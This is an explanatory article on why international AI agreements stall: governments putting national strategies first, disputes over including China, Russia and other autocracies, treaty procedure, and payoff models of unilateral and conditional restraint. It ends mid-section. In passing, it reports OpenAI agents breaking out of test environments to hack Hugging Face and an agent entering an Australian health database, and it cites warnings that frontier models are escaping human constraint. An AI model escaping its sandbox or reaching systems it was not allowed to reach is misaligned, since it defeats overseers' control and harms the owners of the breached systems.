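# Obstacles to an international AI agreement: national strategies first, and the inclusion of China, Russia and other authoritarian states

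## What an international AI agreement is, and the two obstacles to it

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments about artificial intelligence. It can cover how armies use AI, what companies may build, how states protect people's rights against automated decisions, or whom to contact when an AI system goes wrong. Some agreements are treaties, which bind the states that join them under international law, while others are non-binding declarations.

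Interest in such agreements has grown fast. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026); four years earlier, five delegations raised it. Very little of this discussion has led to law, and two obstacles explain much of why. Governments want to settle their national AI strategies before they accept common rules, and they disagree about whether China, Russia and other authoritarian states should be parties.

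### From negotiation to entry into force

Treaties are made through long-established, fairly standard steps, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes, mostly following the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Delegates first negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes its wording. At a conference convened for the purpose, a two-thirds majority of states can adopt a treaty, unless the same majority chooses another procedure. Some forums instead require consensus, so any participant can block a decision.

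Signature comes next. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed is not yet bound by the treaty. It has signalled that it intends to proceed, and it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state agrees to be bound when it ratifies. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home, usually from a legislature, and to pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state can also attach a reservation, which exempts it from a particular provision, so long as the treaty permits this and the exemption does not defeat the treaty's purpose.

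A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, and the negotiators choose the conditions for that. They commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, and sometimes also require that a certain category of states be among those ratifying. If they specify nothing, the presumption is that every negotiating state must consent first. These conditions partly determine which states have to be included. If an AI treaty needed ratification by every state with large data centres, any one of those states could prevent it from entering into force. A treaty that needed only a set number of ratifications could enter into force without them, but it would bind only the states that had joined.

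A treaty can take years to enter into force. The Vienna Convention, which dates from 1969, did so in January 1980. Negotiators who want to move faster can let parties apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime.

A declaration usually involves none of this. Diplomats often choose the word to signal that they are stating aspirations and not creating obligations, as they did with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But a text's legal status depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties and put them in writing, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty. A communication channel gives two governments a way to reach each other and need not limit what either of them does.

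### Four kinds of agreement, and who has to join each

The most modest kind of agreement is incident notification, in which governments promise to warn each other when an AI system does something dangerous. The United States and China announced a channel for this in September 2026. The White House described it in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council confirmed it in a separate statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The wording is nearly identical, except that the American version has "SI", for superintelligence, where the Chinese one has "AI". The channel is not a treaty, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,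 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Two governments are enough to set up such a line, but it is less clear whether two are enough to make it useful. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts. A line between Washington and Beijing would not include Australia.

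Limits on military use are harder to agree on. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had 128 parties when they met in Geneva in November 2026 (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Midway through the meeting, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled legal status (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to both American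 and Russian opposition.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, in the same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is close to what many of the states in Geneva wanted, but it is a minister's account of a conversation rather than a treaty commitment. This kind of agreement needs to include the states whose armies build and field the weapons, because a ban without them would mostly bind countries that had no such weapons to give up.

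Limits on the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, exist only as proposals. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines one in which the parties would cap the computing power (the specialised chips and data centres) that a developer may use to train a single model. Progress would slow but not stop, because better data and algorithms would still improve models under the cap. Finke recommends that the cap last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for raising it, and that any party have the right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

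Finke assumes that China and the NATO members sign, and that some states with much less capability stay out. The list of signatories is short because AI capacity is concentrated. The United States and China hold roughly 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

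The remaining kind consists of rules that protect rights, such as those in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights. Almost any group of states can usefully adopt such rules without waiting for others. If France promises to protect people in France from abusive uses of AI, those people benefit whether or not China has made the same promise. Companies may complain that competitors abroad face lighter rules, but people in the participating states are still protected.

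Which states must join therefore depends on the agreement. A military agreement without Russia would leave out one of the states whose conduct the agreement is meant to change. Finke's cap on training does not rely on Russia signing, a hotline between Washington and Beijing does not involve Russia, and a rights convention can work without it. People who argue about "including Russia in an AI treaty" may disagree only because they have different treaties in mind.

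### The two obstacles

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and regulating AI in its own interest. Governments tend to want their strategies settled before they promise anything abroad, and in 2026 the large ones were still rewriting theirs. A US executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The European Union postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Negotiators can hardly offer other countries an obligation that their own government has just rejected or postponed. Tanner and colleagues, who describe both measures, also report that in consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, governments were the only group of participants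 to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups put safety first. This suggests that governments are focused more on capacity than on safety, but it doesn't prove that they oppose common rules, since a poorer country may reasonably make help with its own capacity a condition of signing.

The other obstacle is disagreement about membership. Some governments would rather work in like-minded groups, which admit states by shared political values or alliance. They worry that an authoritarian government would sign and then cheat where outsiders cannot check, or would negotiate until the text no longer protected rights. But a limit on dangerous systems does little good if a state able to build them is not bound by it. Both arguments have merit, and their weight depends on the kind of agreement. Leaving out a capable state matters a great deal for a cap on frontier AI but fairly little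 for a rights convention.

Each obstacle makes the other worse. If a government's strategy is to stay ahead of a named rival, an equal limit on both countries looks like a concession, because the leader gives up the chance to extend its lead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a president who has promised to protect that margin will struggle to defend a treaty that treats China as an equal party. For example, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump agreed with Xi on the alert system in September 2026 but showed little appetite at the time for further safeguards, because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

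The second obstacle also reinforces the first. If the rival stays outside the agreement, its laboratories remain unbound, and every government inside has a reason to keep its own rules light. Finke's discussion of withdrawal shows how this could undo even a treaty already in force. In the case he considers most representative, a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading parties. He recommends a notice period for withdrawal of only four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and the parties would want time to stay ahead.

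Rivalry does not always prevent agreement. The United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents while openly competing for supremacy, probably because the channel does not weaken either country's position. If so, the more an agreement would require the leading country to give up, the more likely rivalry is to block it.

### What "authoritarian" means

An authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the widely used V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but with too little fairness or freedom of expression and association for the vote to count as free. An electoral democracy holds elections that do count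 as free, and a liberal democracy also protects civil liberties and has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. Both types of autocracy are authoritarian in the sense used here. China is classed as a closed autocracy and Russia as an electoral one.

China's government calls its own system a democracy, so an agreement that labelled states "authoritarian" would insult a party whose signature it might need. The category also extends far beyond China and Russia. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though allowing for measurement error, the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The 92 include India, Singapore and Ukraine. They also include three NATO members, Hungary, Türkiye and, as a borderline case, Albania, so the allied side of Finke's imagined treaty already contains three autocracies. Kazakhstan and El Salvador,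 which V-Dem's researchers class as electoral autocracies, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026.

Regime classifications also change. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in the 2025 data. A treaty that admitted states by regime type would need someone to classify them and to decide what happens to a party whose classification falls. Naming the states or setting a capability threshold would avoid that problem. In practice, the dispute over "authoritarian states" seems to be mostly about China and Russia, and what each could do inside or outside an agreement.

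### The position in December 2026

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, but the United States and China are talking about AI risk, and the UN's Global Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. Two rival organisations exist: Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the summer, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July on China's proposal.

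## Why governments put national AI strategies first

The first national AI strategies were plans for research and industry and contained little about common rules. Canada published the earliest in March 2017 and put C$125 million into a programme to keep AI researchers in the country. Four months later China's State Council issued a far more ambitious plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In February 2019 Donald Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI, and Vladimir Putin approved a Russian strategy that October.

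Stanford University's AI Index counted 24 new national AI strategies in 2019, the busiest year, and 75 in all by the end of 2023, which left nearly 120 of the UN's 193 members without one. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, counted 89 by the same date, only six of them from the least developed countries. The totals differ partly because it is a matter of judgment whether a ministry's digital roadmap counts as an AI strategy. Both counts are now three years old, and other governments, such as Kenya's, have published strategies since.

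The current American and Chinese documents are more outward-looking. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan followed three days later. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares the two and finds much the same content despite opposite rhetoric: faster adoption of AI at home, government help for exports and open-source models, and management of risks in ways that do not hold back development. The White House plan has more authority because it gives tasks to named agencies, while China released its plan at a conference in Shanghai, and it is mostly useful as a sign of where policy is heading. Russia revised its own strategy in February 2024. When a government adopts a strategy of this kind, it decides much of what its diplomats can later agree to.

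### Five causes

A government that does not know what disadvantages a rule would bring has good reason to keep the rule domestic, so that it can change it later. China's current Five-Year Plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", which a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* explains as letting innovation go ahead and stepping in quickly when a concrete risk appears. In November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised to review the AI rules regularly and revise outdated ones promptly, according to Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'"). An agency can revise its own rules in months, whereas amending a treaty requires the consent of other governments.

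American policy shows how quickly a government's view of its interests can change. Just Security describes the Biden administration as preoccupied with the capabilities of frontier models, and the Trump administration as more interested in getting AI used across the economy. A treaty based on the Biden administration's view in 2024 would have bound a government that no longer held that view by 2025. Uncertainty also lets each government emphasise whichever risk suits it. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies essential partners in controlling it, while European talk of ethics extends Europe's expertise in data protection. The point about America is now out of date, since by September 2025 the White House was dismissing existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

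Competition for economic and military advantage is the most familiar reason. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI was the most significant factor in medium-term competitiveness and growth, and added, "you snooze, you lose". Just Security reads the two action plans as showing that both governments expect to deal with the risks after they have secured an advantage, and that neither wants strong safety measures that the other might ignore. The fear of being the only side to comply is by itself a reason for an agreement, because a rule binding both sides would remove it. But both governments also hope to win, and an agreement would remove some of that hope.

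In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Tanner and colleagues, it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An administration that rejects such limits from its own suppliers seems unlikely to accept them from a foreign government. Putin linked AI to national power in 2017, when he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

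A government may also want other countries to adopt its rules, which is easier if it has written them first. The United States plans to do this through trade. The White House wants to sell "full-stack" packages, in which a buyer gets several layers of AI technology from American suppliers in a single deal, and to favour countries that align their export controls with its own. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a July 2025 executive order lists American standards and governance models as exports alongside the technology. China relies more on open-source models and on institutions. An NDRC plan of July 2026 encourages countries to build international open-source communities together and offers developing countries help with digital and AI skills, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation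 on AI* (2026).

The United States and China compete closely in open-source AI. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of global open-source model downloads over the past year and American ones for 15.8%, according to research by MIT and Hugging Face cited by Phoenix AI Research Institute. Both countries' exports also have political content. The US plan would remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the government's AI risk guidance, and Chinese regulators check that models conform to socialist values. A government that thinks its own approach may become the default sees a negotiated text as diluting it. CSIS argues that norms developed by international consensus would reduce American influence.

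Governments also need a majority at home. In the United States, a treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so it needs votes from both parties. The federal government has not yet settled domestic AI policy, let alone international policy. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, writes that it has resisted the states' initiatives and "punted responsibility to Congress". The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, so any treaty Trump signs after January will go to a Senate run by the other party. An arrangement that needs no Senate vote, such as the incident channel with China, avoids this problem.

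China's leaders face no such vote, but they still have to bring ministries, provinces and companies into line. In March 2026 the justice minister promised to speed up research on AI legislation. By May the State Council had put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In November the NDRC was still promising to speed up the legislation.

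Poorer states often lack the capacity to do any of this. Algeria's minister for African affairs, Ahmed Attaf, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that Africa had 18% of the world's people and 1% of its capacity to store and process data. A state with so little capacity would lose nothing directly from a cap on large training runs, but the cap would not give it the computing power it lacks. It may also have too few officials to enforce what it signs. The UN's scientific panel on AI lists governance and public-service capacity, infrastructure and talent among the things that divide countries.

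The best evidence that this affects what governments ask for comes from the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, where governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. The consultations ran for six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The ranking combines all governments, so it doesn't show how much poorer countries influenced the result, though developing countries are a large majority of the UN's members. Many of them have no national strategy to protect and want the means to develop one, so "national first" means something different to them than it does in Washington.

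### How a national strategy changes what can be agreed

The standard account of how domestic politics limits diplomacy is the political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. It describes negotiation as a two-level game in which governments bargain with each other and each government also bargains with the people at home whose approval it needs. Putnam called this approval "ratification", and used the term for any decision process, formal or informal, that a country needs to endorse or carry out a deal. This includes agreement among ministries as well as a parliamentary vote, so the theory also applies to authoritarian states.

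Each country has a set of terms that could win approval at home, which Putnam called its win-set. Countries can agree only on terms in the overlap between their win-sets, which is the bargaining range.

On an invented scale of AI regulation, 0 means no rules for developers and 10 means that a developer needs a government licence for every large training run. At 5, developers have to report serious incidents. At 6, outsiders test models after release, and at 7 they test them before release. State A's government could win domestic support for anything from 3 to 7, and state B's for anything from 6 to 9. The bargaining range therefore runs from 6, the higher of the two minimums, to 7, the lower of the two maximums. The negotiators can agree on outside testing and argue about whether it comes before or after release.

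Now suppose A adopts a national strategy that rules out compulsory outside tests. A's range shrinks to 3–5 while B's is still 6–9, so nothing A can accept is strict enough for B. A deal would require A to revise its strategy or B to lower its minimum to 5, perhaps in exchange for something it wants on another subject.

A government may narrow its range on purpose. If A's strategy had stopped at 6 instead of 5, the only possible deal would have been 6, the more lenient of the two original outcomes. Putnam, following the economist Thomas Schelling, argued that a negotiator who can truthfully say "my parliament will never accept more" gets better terms. But if A misjudges the other side's minimum and holds out for a 6 that the other side won't accept, there is no deal.

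Domestic law can also widen the range. In 1977 the US Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that foreign competitors could still pay bribes, and Germany even let its firms deduct them from their taxes. American business now had a reason to want an international rule, because it was already bound by the domestic one. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement among the industrial democracies of the OECD, and they signed an anti-bribery convention in 1997. On the scale, if a law already holds A's companies to 7, a treaty at 7 adds almost no burden for them and holds their rivals to the same standard.

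That took twenty years because American law could do little to change what German politics would accept. The kind of law also mattered. A statute that puts duties on companies tends to make a country willing to accept stricter terms, whereas one that forbids the government to regulate makes it less willing. Strict rules can also raise the minimum a country will accept, because it may refuse a weak treaty for fear of undermining its own rules. The EU could do this to protect its AI Act.

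China may soon provide an example of widening in AI. At the November briefing, Wang said that developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If that becomes law, Chinese officials will routinely hold the information that the incident channel with Washington is meant to carry, and Chinese companies will already have done the work of reporting it. A promise to share some of it would then require less of them, though officials might still not pass it on.

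Real agreements cover several subjects at once, which the single scale doesn't capture. A government may be willing to go to 5 on incident reports but refuse to go above 0 on licensing. Trying to settle both in one text can therefore fail even where a separate deal on incidents would succeed.

### What the American, Chinese and Russian governments say

The United States set out its objection to global rules most fully at the Security Council in September 2025. The United Nations summarises the debate in *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for coherent global regulation and a legally binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and Panama called urgently for an international regulatory framework. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, answered that the United States would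 "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". CSIS notes that no other country pushed back in this way. It traces the US position to the AI Action Plan of two months earlier, in which the White House complained that international bodies promoted "burdensome regulations" and were open to Chinese influence.

A year later, on 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. French diplomats argued that the subject belonged there because frontier models make dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He still rejected global governance, but his wording allows for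 dialogue.

Trump repeated the message in Shenzhen in November 2026, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), but accounts of his exact words differ. Castillo and Kurtenbach report that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, and Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses the same word in Turkish. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on White House pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". In the first version he rejects rules made abroad, while in the second he seems to reject strong rules made in Washington too. In both versions he also said that the technology had "some bad elements" which needed very careful management.

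His domestic policy fits either version. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that ruled out compulsory licensing, sets up a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". Tanner and colleagues note that it gives no purpose for the government's voluntary early access beyond identifying a model as covered, and never directly mentions testing. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives only a consultative role to the government's standards body, which already had testing agreements with the main laboratories. On the invented scale this is a low ceiling, but one that is easy to change, since a president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress.

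China's government, unlike America's, speaks in favour of global AI rules. At the 2025 debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for an international consensus on AI governance and criticised "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. In Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. He also called AI an engine of growth, urged APEC's members to use it to upgrade their industries, and announced $20 million for cooperation within the group. CSIS researchers see China's support for the UN as self-interested, because it gives Beijing a way to weaken American leadership and win over developing countries.

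At the NDRC's briefing on 3 November 2026, Wang promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law, with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to accelerate work on comprehensive AI legislation") also reports that China still has no unified national AI law. Wang promised transition periods to lighten the burden on companies, along with regulatory sandboxes in which they can experiment under looser rules. Wang also said that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone, and called for global rules and joint safety standards within a multilateral framework, as quoted in Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) ("AI safety challenges require all countries to face them together").

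Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay with a much starker view of the danger. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival, and that no single country could contain such risks.

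Qing Yuan nevertheless proposes fairly gentle remedies. Every sovereign state should be free to choose a model of governance that suits its own conditions, without having a single regulatory template imposed on it. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust through the UN and WAICO, the organisation China founded in July, by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. They would hold long-term dialogue on harder subjects such as autonomous weapons. The subjects for early cooperation do not include loss of control, the gravest danger in the essay. Someone designing an international agreement could fairly ask the Chinese government why not, since it has already agreed to a channel for AI incidents with the United States.

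Russia's AI strategy is mainly about independence. Putin approved it by decree in 2019, and it runs to 2030. Its aims include national security and technological sovereignty, which means relying on Russian technology where possible. Russia revised the strategy in 2024, after Western sanctions had cut off its access to many advanced chips. At the UN Security Council in 2025, the Russian delegate forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and warned that rich countries would gain more from it than poor ones. This language is closer to China's than to America's. Russia's conduct at the Geneva weapons talks in November 2026 is a better guide to its position on binding limits than its speeches are.

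### A real sequence or a polite refusal

Governments often say or imply that they will consider common rules once their national strategy is in place. A government that means this should be able to name the step it is waiting for. It would draft its domestic rules with room for a later commitment, keep sending officials with the authority to negotiate, and take up common rules once the step was complete. A government that is really refusing would do little of this. It might give no date, add a new preliminary step each time it finished the last one, or write its objection to common rules into the strategy itself.

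Up to 2024, the United States seems to have set national AI policy first and made international commitments afterwards, sometimes within days. Donald Trump signed his first executive order on AI in February 2019, and that May the United States endorsed the OECD's principles on AI. Joe Biden signed his own order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and in 2024 it led a UN resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's treaty. The significance of this pattern is limited, because most of these commitments were not binding and officials were probably preparing the national and international measures at the same time, but having a national policy did not prevent the United States from making international commitments.

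Since 2025, American policy has not followed the sequence of national strategy first and international agreement second. The United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, before it had its AI Action Plan, but CSIS notes that officials had not yet rejected global governance outright. They did so in September, two months after the plan came out. If the lack of a strategy had been the obstacle, completing one should have softened the American position, but it hardened. The change of administration explains this better than unfinished work at home.

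Despite this refusal, the administration agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents and sent a White House adviser to the UN's July dialogue, after staying away from its launch. It seems to object most to universal bodies with authority over AI and to compulsory licensing, and much less to narrow arrangements it can enter directly with another government. The process for designating covered frontier models could also be useful later, since any limit on frontier AI must define which models it covers. A negotiator who wants the United States in an agreement would therefore do better to propose something that creates no new authority, or to wait for a different administration, than to wait for the US strategy to be finished.

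China is harder to classify. It has named the comprehensive law as a domestic step, but it has not made its support for global rules wait for that law, so "national first" describes its diplomacy poorly. The label fits the substance of its position better, because a global framework in which each state picks its own model of governance would require little of China that it had not already chosen. Support on those terms is weak evidence that China would accept international constraints. Stronger evidence would be a draft law that let Chinese regulators apply an internationally agreed standard to Chinese laboratories, or an offer from Chinese diplomats of a specific limit that would constrain those laboratories.

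There is less evidence about Russia. Its strategy has no obvious step after which it would be more willing to accept limits. In Geneva it objected to negotiating itself, and domestic legislation would not remove that objection. On autonomous weapons, at least, Russia appears to be refusing an agreement rather than postponing one.

Poorer states more often do need a national strategy before they can join an international agreement, and other governments can test this fairly cheaply by offering computing power, training and help with drafting laws in return for a signature. A government held back by lack of capacity has good reason to accept. If it takes the help and then asks for something else before signing, lack of capacity was probably not the main obstacle.

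## Choosing the order of national rules and international commitments

A government that wants both national AI rules and an international agreement has to decide what to do first. It can pass its own law and later try to bring other countries' laws into line with it. It can negotiate a treaty and then pass national laws to carry it out. It can join other governments in making national pledges that they review together, as they do on climate change under the Paris Agreement. Or it can make a conditional commitment, which takes effect only when specific other states make the same one.

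The best choice depends largely on what happens to a state that restrains itself while its rival does not.

### What a state risks by restraining itself alone

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race, with invented payoffs for each outcome. If both restrain their developers, each state gets 3, because they avoid the worst dangers and still benefit from AI, only more slowly. If both let them race, each gets 1. If only one state restrains its developers, it gets 0, because it falls behind and still faces the dangers of its rival's systems, while the rival gets 4.

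| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets more by racing, whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

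Now suppose A legislates first and restrains its developers whatever B does. B can follow A's example and get 3, or race and get 4. If B races, A gets 0, less than it had before the law. A can then repeal the law, but it may not catch up with B.

A conditional law gives B a different choice. A's parliament passes the same restraints, but they take effect only when B's equivalent law does. If B does nothing, both keep racing and get 1, but if B matches the law, both get 3. A can no longer get 0 and B can no longer get 4, so B does best by matching.

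This works only if B's law changes what B's laboratories do. B could pass the law and race in secret, which would bring back the payoffs of 4 for B and 0 for A. Suppose A has a probability *p* of catching B early enough to start racing again, in which case both get 1. Cheating then gives B an average of 1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. Complying gives B 3, so B does better by complying if *p* is above one third.

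The chance of detection that A needs rises with the size of the prize. If a secret race were worth 10 to B, B's average payoff from cheating would be 10 − 9*p*, and A would need a more than 78% chance of catching B. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A government that believes this should expect its rivals to be strongly tempted to cheat, and should want good checks on them before it restrains itself.

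A country can safely legislate first on some rules, though. If restraint alone were worth 2 to A instead of 0, A would do better to restrain its developers even while B raced. Many AI rules are probably like this. For example, a law that makes laboratories guard their models against theft costs fairly little and protects the country that passes it. A cap on training runs is closer to the original table, where A does worse if it restrains its developers while B races.

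### What speaks for and against each order

A government that starts with national law can act without waiting for other countries, and it finds out which rules work while it can still change them. Its companies may then want foreign competitors to face the same rules, as American companies did after Congress banned foreign bribery. But national law can be slow too. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act.

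If countries start with a treaty, no country has to restrain itself alone, and national laws match from the beginning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research. The treaty would include verification because the parties don't trust each other.

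Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks broad international agreements on AI are nearly impossible before powerful AI arrives. He expects governments to change their minds about AI several times during the years of negotiation, and to reopen earlier compromises each time. He cites the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on consumer markets. Once AI became politically important, heads of government took over from ministry advisers, distrusted what the advisers had agreed, and nearly let the act fail. Leicht expects narrow deals in response to crises instead, and recommends drafting short, separable proposals that leaders can take up at a summit.

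The incident channel between Washington and Beijing fits this prediction quite well. The two governments announced it about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it covers little beyond warnings. But one narrow deal doesn't show that a broader one is impossible. Leicht's own examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which put real limits on the great powers' fleets once Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race.

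The early history of nuclear weapons is also some reason for caution about starting with a treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Others attribute the plan's failure partly to secrecy and American domestic politics. If the main problem was that one side was far ahead, a US–China treaty should be easier to reach when the gap between the two countries is small.

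A government that commits itself early will also want to be able to withdraw. Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention, parties generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Negotiators who start with a treaty therefore need to include a withdrawal clause.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoids much of this difficulty by letting each country set its own target. Every five years each party submits a new target, which is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. It must report on its progress, and other parties review the reports, but international law doesn't oblige it to hit the target. Nearly every state joined, and the agreement entered into force in less than a year. Barack Obama could join without a Senate vote, but this also made it easy for Donald Trump to leave,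 which he has now done twice. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if countries carried out their pledges in full, compared with the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C.

This method would suit the parts of AI policy where every contribution helps, such as funding safety research or training officials in poorer countries. It is much less suited to limits on frontier AI. If twenty countries cut their emissions and one doesn't, the world still warms less, but a single unrestrained laboratory could build the system everyone else had agreed not to build. AI would also need reviews far more often than every five years.

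A conditional commitment changes nothing until another state matches it, and both sides keep racing in the meantime. The condition can also be too vague. In March 2007 the EU set itself a target of cutting emissions by 20% by 2020 and offered to raise it to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never agreed that they had, and never raised the target. The condition can also name too many states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and thirty years later several of them, including the United States and China, still haven't. A usable condition would name very few states and define exactly what they have to do.

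### How governments banned chemical weapons

The ban on chemical weapons is a useful precedent because governments used nearly all of these methods in turn. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but let states make and store them. In 1969 Richard Nixon stopped American production. The Soviet Union kept producing, so the United States held back alone for most of the next two decades. It could take that risk because it still had roughly 30,000 tons of chemical weapons and a nuclear arsenal.

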